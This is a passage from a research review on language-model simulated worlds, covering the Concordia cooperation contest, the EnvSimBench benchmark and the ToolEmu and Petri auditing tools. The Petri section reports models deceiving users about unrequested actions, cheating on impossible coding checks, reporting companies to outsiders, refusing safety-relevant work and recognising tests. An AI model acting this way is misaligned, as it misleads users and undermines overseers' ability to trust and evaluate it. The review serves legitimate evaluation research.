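This doesn't mean that the agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins, the buyer can resell for 4, and the price can be anything from 1 to 4. The seller's profit then ranges from −1 to 2 coins, which is rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. Refusing every offer earns nothing and scores 0.33. Selling at 3, which splits the gain equally, scores 0.67. To score 1, the seller has to sell at 4, which leaves the buyer with no gain.

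The organisers included a ready-made "rational agent" as a baseline, and only five submissions did clearly better. Most did about as well or worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a results page from March 2025, reports 15 submissions above the highest baseline. Both figures can be right, because 15 submissions rank above the rational agent in the main ranking, but most of their leads are too small to be sure of.

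Before the contest, the organisers also tagged each scenario with the skills it should require. Expected scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour (recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately). Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tests the skills it was meant to.

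That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Four of the five substrates, all but Haggling, have the persuasion tag. If every scenario carries the tags of its substrate, the effect of persuasion is mostly the difference between Haggling and the other four. Likewise, only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag, and only Reality Show has the tag for conventions. A substrate's scores could also be low because of its theoretical minimum and maximum, regardless of the skills it requires.

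Smith and colleagues also estimated a profile of abilities for each agent, using the method Tešić and colleagues used on the Melting Pot contest. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These profiles depend on the same tags. For some agents, every statistical model the researchers tried predicted new scores less accurately than guessing the agent's average.

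### Five finalists and several rankings

The paper gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. Five submitted agents reached the final, and the rational agent played as the sixth. The foundation's results page confirms the five submitted finalists, listing three winners and two honourable mentions.

Raw scores from different scenarios are hard to combine, because a coin in Fruitville isn't worth the same as an evening in the right pub. The main ranking therefore used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend only on who does better than whom. On the usual scale, agent A should beat agent B with probability

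$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R$ is an agent's rating. The leader before the final had 1588 points and the rational agent 1477, so the leader should win about 65% of their comparisons.

Elo puts everyone on a single scale, which can hide circular results. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in one scenario, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in a third. A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so no ranking agrees with every majority. Smith and colleagues therefore added methods from voting theory, which treat each scenario as a voter:

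- **Copeland's method** counts how many rivals an agent beats by a majority.
- **Ranked Pairs** accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.
- **Iterative Maximal Lotteries** looks for an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that no rival beats by a majority. It places that at the top and repeats the search with the rest.

Another ranking treats every run as a vote, without averaging the runs first. The table gives positions among the 26 agents before the final, listing tied agents in the paper's order. The last column gives the Elo position in the final.

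| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Single runs | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |

The ranking methods agree fairly well on which agents are good but not on which is best. Before the final, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th, depending on the method. The paper says this agent was never in the top five at that stage, but its own rankings contradict this. In the final, when the finalists played one another, all the methods put the same three agents on top. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, fell from first place to last by Elo and to fourth by the voting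 methods. Its earlier lead may have depended on the partners it met.

### Reasons for the low scores

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the results don't show the limit of what language models could do.

Luck could produce a similar drop. If a team tries 30 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Scores on the public leaderboard varied so much that several teams aimed for consistency instead of occasional high scores. Participants also complained that a mid-contest change to the evaluation model had disrupted their comparisons.

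The language model was another problem. It sometimes produced no meaningful output, and participants often saw an agent say one thing and do another. A worker who promises to strike and then goes to work appears to have betrayed the others, but the model may have lost track of the plan.

Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and is now far behind current ones. Newer models would probably keep to their plans better, but they might not all cooperate in the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in ten cooperation games and finds that cooperation differs by provider and generation. Huynh and colleagues found that several recent models paid a fair share even when doing so could not benefit them. In Haggling, this habit might lead to quick deals at bad prices.

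### Who decides what counts as cooperation

Smith and colleagues avoided the old problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's by deciding in advance which strategies count as cooperative. But their choice isn't neutral. In the labour scenario, workers cooperate by standing together, which leaves the boss, who is also a character, worse off and looks like collusion from the boss's side.

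The paper also describes the score in two ways. In the general protocol, it depends on the share of players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. The contest scored agents on their individual returns, on the grounds that they had to cooperate skilfully to do well. In the bargaining example, the merchants do have to cooperate to reach a trade, but once they agree to trade, every extra coin for one comes from the other. A seller who gets 2.75 for the apple earns more than one who accepts 2, although both deals benefit both sides.

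The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the competition, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Ranking agents by their own returns measures their effect on social welfare only indirectly. Trivedi and colleagues had recommended several measures of social welfare for the same reason after the Melting Pot contest.

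### Agent errors and narrator errors

A low score could also result from the game master's errors. If the merchants agree on 1.25 coins but the game master writes that they agreed on 1.50, the seller gets credit for a price it never negotiated. The contest paper reports no separate measure of such errors. According to its checklist, running the experiments required only calls to Gemma 2, so the same small model apparently also narrated the world and scored the outcomes.

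If the narrator's mistakes affect all agents alike, they mostly add noise, and the ranking can still be roughly right. But a narrator might favour certain agents, for instance by letting the more eloquent merchant win, and averaging over more runs would not remove that bias. The researchers used a language model to check whether each agent's actions matched the strategy in its code. This can reveal an agent that fails to follow its own plan, but not a narrator that gets the consequences wrong.

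*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a later Concordia study, measures how often language-model agents behave corruptly when they play government institutions, and tries to limit the narrator's influence on the outcome. The narrator, called the game master, may only react, and must not introduce corruption into the story or change an agent's decision. A consent check prevents one agent from forcing another to act, and a separate language model judges the transcripts. These precautions make it less likely that the game master causes the corruption, though it can still misjudge the result of an action.

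Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, come closer to measuring the two kinds of error separately. They ran 200 short Concordia simulations with GPT-4o-mini (which the abstract calls GPT-4) to test whether agents take account of what others know. In one scenario, a character asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should say that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can be opened despite the broken handle.

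For each character, the model chose one of four actions. It often chose the wrong one, and telling it what the other character knew did not consistently help. The game master then wrote an event statement and described how the event affected each character. GPT-4o-mini rated how well these effects fitted the action and the original scene, and two human annotators checked the ratings. The highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5.

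Part of the trouble was that information got lost in the event statement. In one case, the game master's input included a character's belief about whether someone had noticed his sister. The event statement left this out, and the effect the game master wrote next did not fit the scene.

The rating still reflects more than the narrator's errors. It also covers qualities such as insight and completeness, so a low rating may mean that the description was shallow rather than false. The agent's mistakes can affect the rating too, because if the agent does something senseless, even an accurate description of the consequences may seem out of place. Lombardi and Lenci warn that having the model rate its own output risks circular reasoning, and their result comes from a single small model.

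Repeating the contest with a stronger model would raise the same problem, because replacing Gemma 2 everywhere would change the agents, the game master and the scorer at once. A cleaner test would first give the new model only to the agents, and then only to the game master and the scorer. The software has also changed since the contest, which ran on version 1.8.9 of Concordia. In *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, Vezhnevets and Leibo present the redesigned version as a more robust environment. Scores from the new version would be comparable with the 2024 scores only if the old agents also played in it.

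## EnvSimBench: how often a language model updates the world correctly

Lombardi and Lenci could only rate the game master's descriptions, because a story rarely has a single correct continuation. Errors are easier to count when the language model imitates a world that exists as a program. The program computes the true next state, the model predicts it, and a script compares the two. Such tests are still uncommon. In their survey, Li and colleagues found established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but little research on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the system it stands for.

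### Text games in 2024

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 single steps from 31 short text games about everyday science, such as mixing paint or running a bath. Each state lists the game's objects and their properties. GPT-4 received the current state, the player's action and, in most versions of the test, an explanation of the rules. It then had to write out the next state.

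When a step changed something, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action than on changes that happen on their own. For example, turning on a tap has the direct effect that the tap is running, and the cup underneath then fills on its own. In separate tests, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of direct effects and 49.7% of changes that happen on their own.

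Four of the researchers tried the task themselves and averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4. But they had picked the five games on which GPT-4 did worst, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

Wang and colleagues also worked out what such an error rate means for a longer game. The chance of getting ten steps in a row right is

$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. This assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent, but even a much better simulator would struggle over a long run, as in the bakery example.

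GPT-4 is now outdated, and later work trained models specifically for this task. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning on the same dataset. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points on steps that change nothing, but by only 8.9 points on steps that change something.

### A program as referee

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models on 400 single steps from 167 environments. Each environment is a small database with tools for reading and changing it, such as a system for managing mutual funds or one that checks one-time passwords.

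The environments come from *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models write each environment once, as a Python program that then runs as ordinary code. To collect the test steps, Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini use each environment's tools for up to 30 steps while the program recorded each call, its reply, and the state before and after.

The model under test receives the full state before the step, the tool call and the tool's source code. It returns the reply that an agent would see and a list of changes to the state. The scoring program applies this list to the old state and calculates two scores:

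$$\text{FM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_i = o_i], \qquad \text{CM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s_i, \hat{\Delta}_i) = s'_i]$$

For step $i$, $o_i$ is the program's reply and $\hat{o}_i$ is the model's. The state before the step is $s_i$, the true state afterwards is $s'_i$, and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the model's list of changes. Feedback Match (FM) is 1 if the model's reply, which the agent reads, exactly matches the program's, and 0 otherwise. Config Match (CM) is 1 if applying the model's changes to $s_i$ gives exactly $s'_i$, and 0 otherwise, so a model that gets four of five changes right scores 0.

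Every step starts from the true state, so a mistake in one step can't carry over to the next. The test therefore measures single updates and leaves out the gradual drift that Wang and colleagues worried about.

### Results

Of the 400 steps, 100 change nothing, because the tool only looks something up or rejects the call. All seven models kept the state correct in 99 to 100% of these. The table shows their scores, in percent, on the 300 steps that change something. The last column comes from a second evaluation, in which the models could reason before answering.

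| Model | Correct reply | Correct state | Correct state with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 19.0 |

Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's score but made little difference to the other models' scores. A program that always answered "nothing changed" would get all of the other 100 steps right, so the near-perfect results on those steps are less impressive than they look. The same program would score 25% on Config Match for the whole benchmark, while the best of the seven models scored 42.3% without reasoning.

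Accuracy depends heavily on how many changes a step makes. The averages in the table therefore depend on the choice of steps, and two-thirds of the 300 steps make three to six changes. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 steps for each number of changes from zero to twelve. In that set, the models got the state right in 53 to 81% of steps with one change, 22 to 39% with two, and 1 to 6% with five.

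EnvSimBench calls this drop a "state-change cliff", though accuracy doesn't fall steadily. With seven changes, it recovers to between 6 and 24%. Some large updates are easy because they repeat one pattern. For example, when a tool blocks a holiday home for ten consecutive days, the program adds ten nearly identical entries. Updates that change several unrelated fields are much harder.

### Returning a piece of equipment

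One tool in the benchmark records the return of borrowed equipment. The program makes five changes, updating four fields and adding a record to a log. For a drill, the four fields might be its status, its borrower, the return date and the number of drills in stock.

DeepSeek gave the correct reply and updated three of the four fields, but left out the fourth and the log record. Claude also left out the log record, and it entered a status that sounds right but doesn't occur in the code, like writing "returned" for a drill that the program marks "available". Gemini, GLM-5 and MiniMax made up the same status and also missed a field and the log record. GPT-5.4 gave the correct reply, got all four fields right and updated the log, but filed the new record under the wrong key.

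All of these answers score 0 on Config Match, although some are much better than others. The program generates the key for the log record when it runs, so a model can match it only by luck. GPT-5.4's version of the world would be good enough for almost any purpose. DeepSeek's is missing a transaction, and one of the four fields is out of date.

A missing log record is a typical error. When an update required three or more changes, including an addition to the state, and the model got the resulting state wrong, it had left out the addition in 68 to 79% of cases.

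### Silent state errors

DeepSeek's mistake is a silent state error, meaning that the update is wrong but the reply is exactly what the real program would have returned. The reply therefore gives an agent that has just handed back the drill no reason to check the update.

With several agents, the first to notice an error in the state may not be the agent whose action was recorded wrongly. Suppose agent A returns a borrowed drill and gets the right confirmation, but the state still lists A as the borrower. Agent B then asks for the drill and is told that A has it. B may conclude that A is hoarding tools, and a researcher who reads only B's side of the transcript may count a failure to cooperate that never happened.

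An appendix to the paper breaks these errors down for six of the models. The table shows what percentage of wrong states came with a correct reply, grouped by how many changes the step should have made.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 89 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 90 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81 | 78 | 82 | 87 | 75 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 84 | 66 | 79 | 23 |
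| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 63 | 73 | 72 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 14 | 28 | 19 | 35 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 29 |

For the first four models, the paper's main text gives a lower range of 50 to 64% on steps with three or more changes. That range can't be right for GLM-5, which gave 198 correct replies and 42 correct states on those 250 steps, according to the detailed results. At least 156 of its 208 wrong states, or 75%, must therefore have come with a correct reply.

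Claude and MiniMax seem to make few silent errors, but mostly because of how they format their replies. Where the program returns a structured record with a success flag and a message, these two models often return only the message, such as "Security not found". The reply then fails the exact match, although an agent would understand it. With reasoning switched on, Claude's share of correct replies on state-changing steps rose from 12% to 61%, but the accuracy of its states hardly improved.

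Liu and colleagues suggest that such models could be the safer choice when a monitoring system treats mismatched replies as a warning. But detecting a mismatch requires the program's replies, and anyone who has those could simply run the program. Without them, the errors of Claude and MiniMax are probably about as hard to notice as the rest.

### How much of the failure is the scoring?

Exact matching also marks models wrong for missing values that nobody could predict. In a step that checks a one-time password, Qwen identified all five fields that had to change and got four of the values right. The fifth was the time of the check, and Qwen's guess was 34 seconds off, so the state counted as wrong.

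Fields of this kind, such as timestamps and automatically generated keys, appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on updates with three or more changes. The six models for which the paper gives this figure get 8 to 19% of these larger updates right. If every failure involving such a field counted as a success, they would get 30 to 42% right. That would greatly overstate their accuracy, because many of those answers also contain other mistakes (GPT-5.4, for instance, predicted no changes in the password step). The objection is fair, but these fields cannot account for most of the failures.

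Some groups in the original benchmark are very small. Only 20 steps involve a rejected call, and some of the groups with many changes contain only four to six steps, so a single answer can shift a score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger set mostly solves this problem. Gemini scores 81% on steps with one change (95% confidence interval 72 to 88%) and 5% on steps with five changes (about 2 to 10%). These intervals are so far apart that sampling error can't explain the drop.

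The programs used to score the models may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark as built without language models, but language models wrote these programs. Song and colleagues kept an environment if a checking model judged at least 85% of its responses to 100 test calls to be correct, so some of the tools may behave oddly. This matters less because the models under test can read the code and only have to follow it.

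### From databases to stories

A program that uses a tool database has to parse each reply, so the exact wording matters there, but it hardly matters when Ana tries to buy bread in a simulated village. Many outcomes of her attempt would be acceptable, and most have no true state to compare with. The benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well a narrator judges people's reactions. It is relevant to the parts of a story that have a right answer, such as who has paid whom and what is left on the shelf.

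For those parts, the test is in some ways easier than real narration. A narrator usually has no complete list of the facts and no code specifying what an action does, and grounded variables supply only part of this missing information. The narrator has to reconstruct the situation from earlier text, some of which may already be wrong.

Models can make mistakes even when the prompt contains the facts they need. In one step, an agent submits three wildlife sightings, all of which the program accepts. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates entered within the same minute, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, but one of those latitudes was 38.75, which is valid. The code doesn't check for duplicates or invalid latitudes. In another step, DeepSeek refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed",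 although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

These mistakes resemble the behavior of real software, which often rejects duplicates and bad coordinates. The models seem to have relied on their general knowledge instead of following this world's rules. A narrator has even more opportunity to make this mistake. If a designer invents a village with unusual customs, the narrator may gradually revert to ordinary ones.

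Narration may work better than the benchmark suggests, because many events in a story change only one or two facts, the kind of update models handle best, and designers can ask the narrator about one quantity at a time. Stronger models than the seven tested have since come out, but reasoning had only a weak effect, which suggests that general improvements may not be enough.

### A small specialised simulator

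Liu and colleagues also trained their own simulator by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 steps, none of them from the benchmark's 167 environments. It got the state right in 45.3% of all steps, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning and 43.5% for the best with reasoning. Its replies were correct in 79.5% of steps, slightly below GLM-5's 80.5%.

This is a good result for a model about one-hundredth the size of Qwen3.5-397B, the large model that got the most states right, but its accuracy still drops sharply when a step makes more changes. The small model got about 27% of the steps that change something right. It did best on steps with up to four changes, got only 2% of those with five right, and did worse than most of the large models on steps with seven or more.

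A version trained only on steps that change something got more states right overall (47.5%), but none of its replies were correct when a tool changed nothing or rejected a call. An agent in that world would keep getting success messages for failed actions.

When the small model replaced the large ones in EnvScaler's pipeline for producing new environments, 204 environments passed the quality check instead of 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. It is less clear whether the additional environments are any good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the material in the quality check resembles the small model's training data.

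### Agents that learn in inaccurate worlds

Agents that train in simulated worlds often improve a great deal, even though language models update those worlds so badly. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a system in which a language model simulates the tools without access to their code or data. The model is given only descriptions of the tools, the format of their replies, an example and the history so far. The researchers then tested the trained agents in the original coded environments.

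*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains. The table shows success rates in percent before and after training. OfficeBench tests work across programs such as calendars and spreadsheets, and ALFWorld tests household tasks described in text. BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and TravelPlanner tests trip planning.

| System | Agent | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
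| Simia | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | τ²-Bench | 36.9 | 58.9 |
| Simia | Qwen3, 8 billion | τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 49.3 |
| Simia | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 |
| GenEnv | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| GenEnv | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | BFCL | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| GenEnv | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 |

Much of this doesn't depend on accurate updates at all. GenEnv's simulator writes tasks and ways to check the answers, but it doesn't predict what an action does to the world. Its reward is

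$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a batch of tasks that the agent solves and $\beta$ sets how sharply the reward falls. The simulator thus earns most when the agent succeeds half the time, which keeps the tasks neither trivial nor hopeless. Guo and colleagues also split the multi-turn tasks in ALFWorld into single steps for scoring, so the test doesn't show how errors build up over a whole task.

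The Simia results in the table come from imitation. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote complete episodes, including the customer's requests, the agent's moves and the tools' replies, and the smaller model learned to reproduce only the agent's moves. It read the tools' replies, including any false ones, but wasn't trained to write them. Its improvement may therefore come more from how well the stronger models played the agent than from how accurately they simulated the tools and the customer.

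Simia's second stage is a better test. In it, an agent learns by reinforcement in a world that o4-mini simulates. On OfficeBench, this raised success from 57.8% to 64.7% for tasks with two programs and from 27.3% to 34.5% for tasks with three. Training in the real environment led to 60.8% and 28.6%. Judging by the percentages, each lead for simulated training amounts to two or three tasks, so the two kinds of training were about equally good.

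Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a scheduling task. The real program returned a fixed error message, while the simulator explained that the meeting clashed with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. EnvSimBench would have marked the simulator's reply wrong because it did not match the program's, but it was more useful for teaching the agent.

Random errors also do less damage to training than one might expect. Suppose a world reports the wrong outcome, success for failure or the reverse, in a share $\varepsilon$ of runs. A strategy that really succeeds with probability $p$ then appears to succeed with probability

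$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

and the apparent difference between two strategies is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the real one. If strategy A succeeds 80% of the time, strategy B 40%, and the world is wrong in 20% of runs, they appear to succeed 68% and 44% of the time. A still looks better, so training still favours it, if more slowly. But a researcher who used the same world to measure how well the strategies work would get both numbers wrong.

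This reassurance doesn't hold when the errors favour one strategy. If the simulator regularly lets agents spend money they don't have, more training will teach them to overspend. Song and colleagues avoid part of this risk by having code inspect the final state and reward the agent for each condition it meets. In Simia's second stage, o4-mini judges success from the transcript, which doesn't show silent state errors.

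The agents from Simia and GenEnv, like CoDreamer's, took their final test outside the simulated world. A study of cooperation inside a narrated world usually has no outside test, so the narrator's errors become part of its findings.

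## ToolEmu and Petri: simulated users and tools for finding misconduct

A tester can't use a real bank to find out whether an AI assistant would empty the wrong account. Building a replica takes time, and the replica handles only the actions its programmers thought of. A language model can instead make up the bank, the customer and the reply to every command, so the test is quick to set up and nobody loses money. The invented bank has to be believable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Exact updates of the kind EnvSimBench measures matter less here, since the bank doesn't have to match an existing one.

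### ToolEmu

In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. GPT-4 read the description of a tool, such as an email program, and wrote the replies the tool might give. The standard emulator was meant to give ordinary, plausible replies, while the adversarial emulator set up situations in which the agent was likely to make a dangerous mistake. Another language model then judged what the agent had done.

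The first collection had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. According to the automatic judge, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid real-world failures. The adversarial emulator is good for finding rare accidents, but its failure rate doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use, because it creates difficult circumstances on purpose.

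### A Petri audit, step by step

Like ToolEmu, Petri simulates tools, but it also simulates users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented the open-source program in *Petri* (2025) and uses it to look for deception, flattery, help with crimes and other misconduct. In one test scenario, the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a user at the start of a manic episode wants support for destructive plans.

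1. A researcher describes the scenario in a short text called a seed instruction.
2. A language model called the auditor works out the details. It invents the user, writes the standing instructions for the model under test, and defines any tools the scenario needs.
3. The auditor writes to the tested model, or target, as the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If the target refuses to go along, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. One audit can therefore have several branches.
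5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours, citing the messages that support each score.

The current version of Petri limits an audit to 30 turns by default and includes 38 behaviours to score and more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. The auditor resembles Concordia's game master, but it also plays every character except the target, and its seed often specifies which failure to look for.

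### What the audits found

For the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each target went through 555 audits and received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They average over many seeds that don't try to provoke the behaviour being scored, so a different mix would give different numbers.

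Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer models and 181 seeds. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 again had a high rate of deception, typically because it took unrequested actions and then misdescribed them when the user asked.

Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the program to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes this will make the results look neutral. Its announcement includes no new scores, so the more recent numbers below come from studies that modify Petri.

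The UK government's AI Security Institute built its own tests on Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which the target works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. A language model flagged a few transcripts as sabotage, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms, mostly cases where the target had a reasonable excuse for doing the task less well. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, for example when it would have reduced a model's tendency to preserve itself.

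This result may not be reliable because, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The models often went on to treat the task as real, so mentioning a test doesn't mean they acted on the suspicion.

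Invented stories can also produce misconduct that might not occur elsewhere. In one group of audits, Anthropic gave targets a routine office task and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some targets reported the company to outsiders, especially if its leaders were involved and the target was working on its own. But some also tried to report it for dumping clean water into the ocean, when the documents called the dumping harmless but urged secrecy. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a scandal.

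### Two ways to measure realism

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may suspect a test. The task itself may be suspicious, as when an assistant learns that it will be replaced and has the means to prevent it. The surroundings may also be unrealistic, with tools that are too convenient or a user who doesn't write like a real one. Better simulation can fix the surroundings but can't do much about the task, because few real users have yet put a model in such a situation.

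Some flaws in simulated environments are easy to measure. In the first version of Petri, simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people did in a large collection of chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

The simplest measure of suspicion is how often the target writes that it may be in a test. This measure misses suspicion the target doesn't express, and it depends on what the tester can read. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in Souly and colleagues' audits, but they couldn't read its reasoning.

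Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a comparison instead. A judge sees one audit and one transcript of real use and has to say which is real. After comparisons with $N$ real transcripts, the realism win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge takes the audit for the real one in pair } n]$$

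A judge that can't tell the difference would be wrong half the time, so $W$ would be about 50%. Even real transcripts can score below 50%. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. $W$ therefore depends on which real transcripts the researchers choose, so win rates from different studies aren't comparable.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two measures as rough bounds on how often a model recognises a test. Spoken suspicion is an underestimate, and the win rate is probably an overestimate because the judge has been told that one of the two transcripts is artificial.

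### What better simulation achieved

Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand. Together these changes reduced spoken suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real material to copy from, including system prompts, tool definitions and program code. They tested this on coding tasks that asked the target to fix a bug. One of the checks was impossible to pass, and the user had forbidden changing the checks. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about preventing a shutdown, the same material left the rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material as well raised it only to 19.3%, so the task itself was the main giveaway here.

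Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two further methods. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result, and a copy of the target criticises them, then picks the one that looks most like real use. The other method, Dish, is now an add-on to Petri. It runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with that program's own instructions and tools (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). The table shows win rates in percent. The coding audits used a separate, smaller set of seeds.

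| Target | Mixed seeds, standard Petri | With critique refinement | Coding seeds, standard Petri | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised the audit more than nine times out of ten. Of the gains from Dish, only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Part of the gain from critique refinement comes from the setup itself, because one copy of the target chooses the messages and another copy judges the finished transcript. This is partly intended, since the simulation has to convince the target, but a different model might still recognise it as a simulation. The targets also voiced less suspicion, which is some independent evidence that the gain is real.

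Dangerous tasks explain only part of what remains. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with these real tasks, neither method on its own reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

### Realism and misconduct

If models behave well only because they recognise a test, more realistic audits should uncover more misconduct. The evidence so far is mixed. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible coding checks about as often in Kissane and colleagues' realistic audits as in the standard ones. With critique refinement, the score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar framework for testing Gemini agents. In Gram, measured sabotage fell close to zero when the surroundings were realistic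 and the agents had fewer nudges to misbehave.

The results are mixed partly because making an audit more realistic also changes what it tests. In Petri 2.0, targets took fewer drastic steps on their own after the revision, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among dull material. Critique refinement made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer contained the situations that triggered them. None of these changes establishes whether a model had been hiding its behaviour.

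### Continuing a real session

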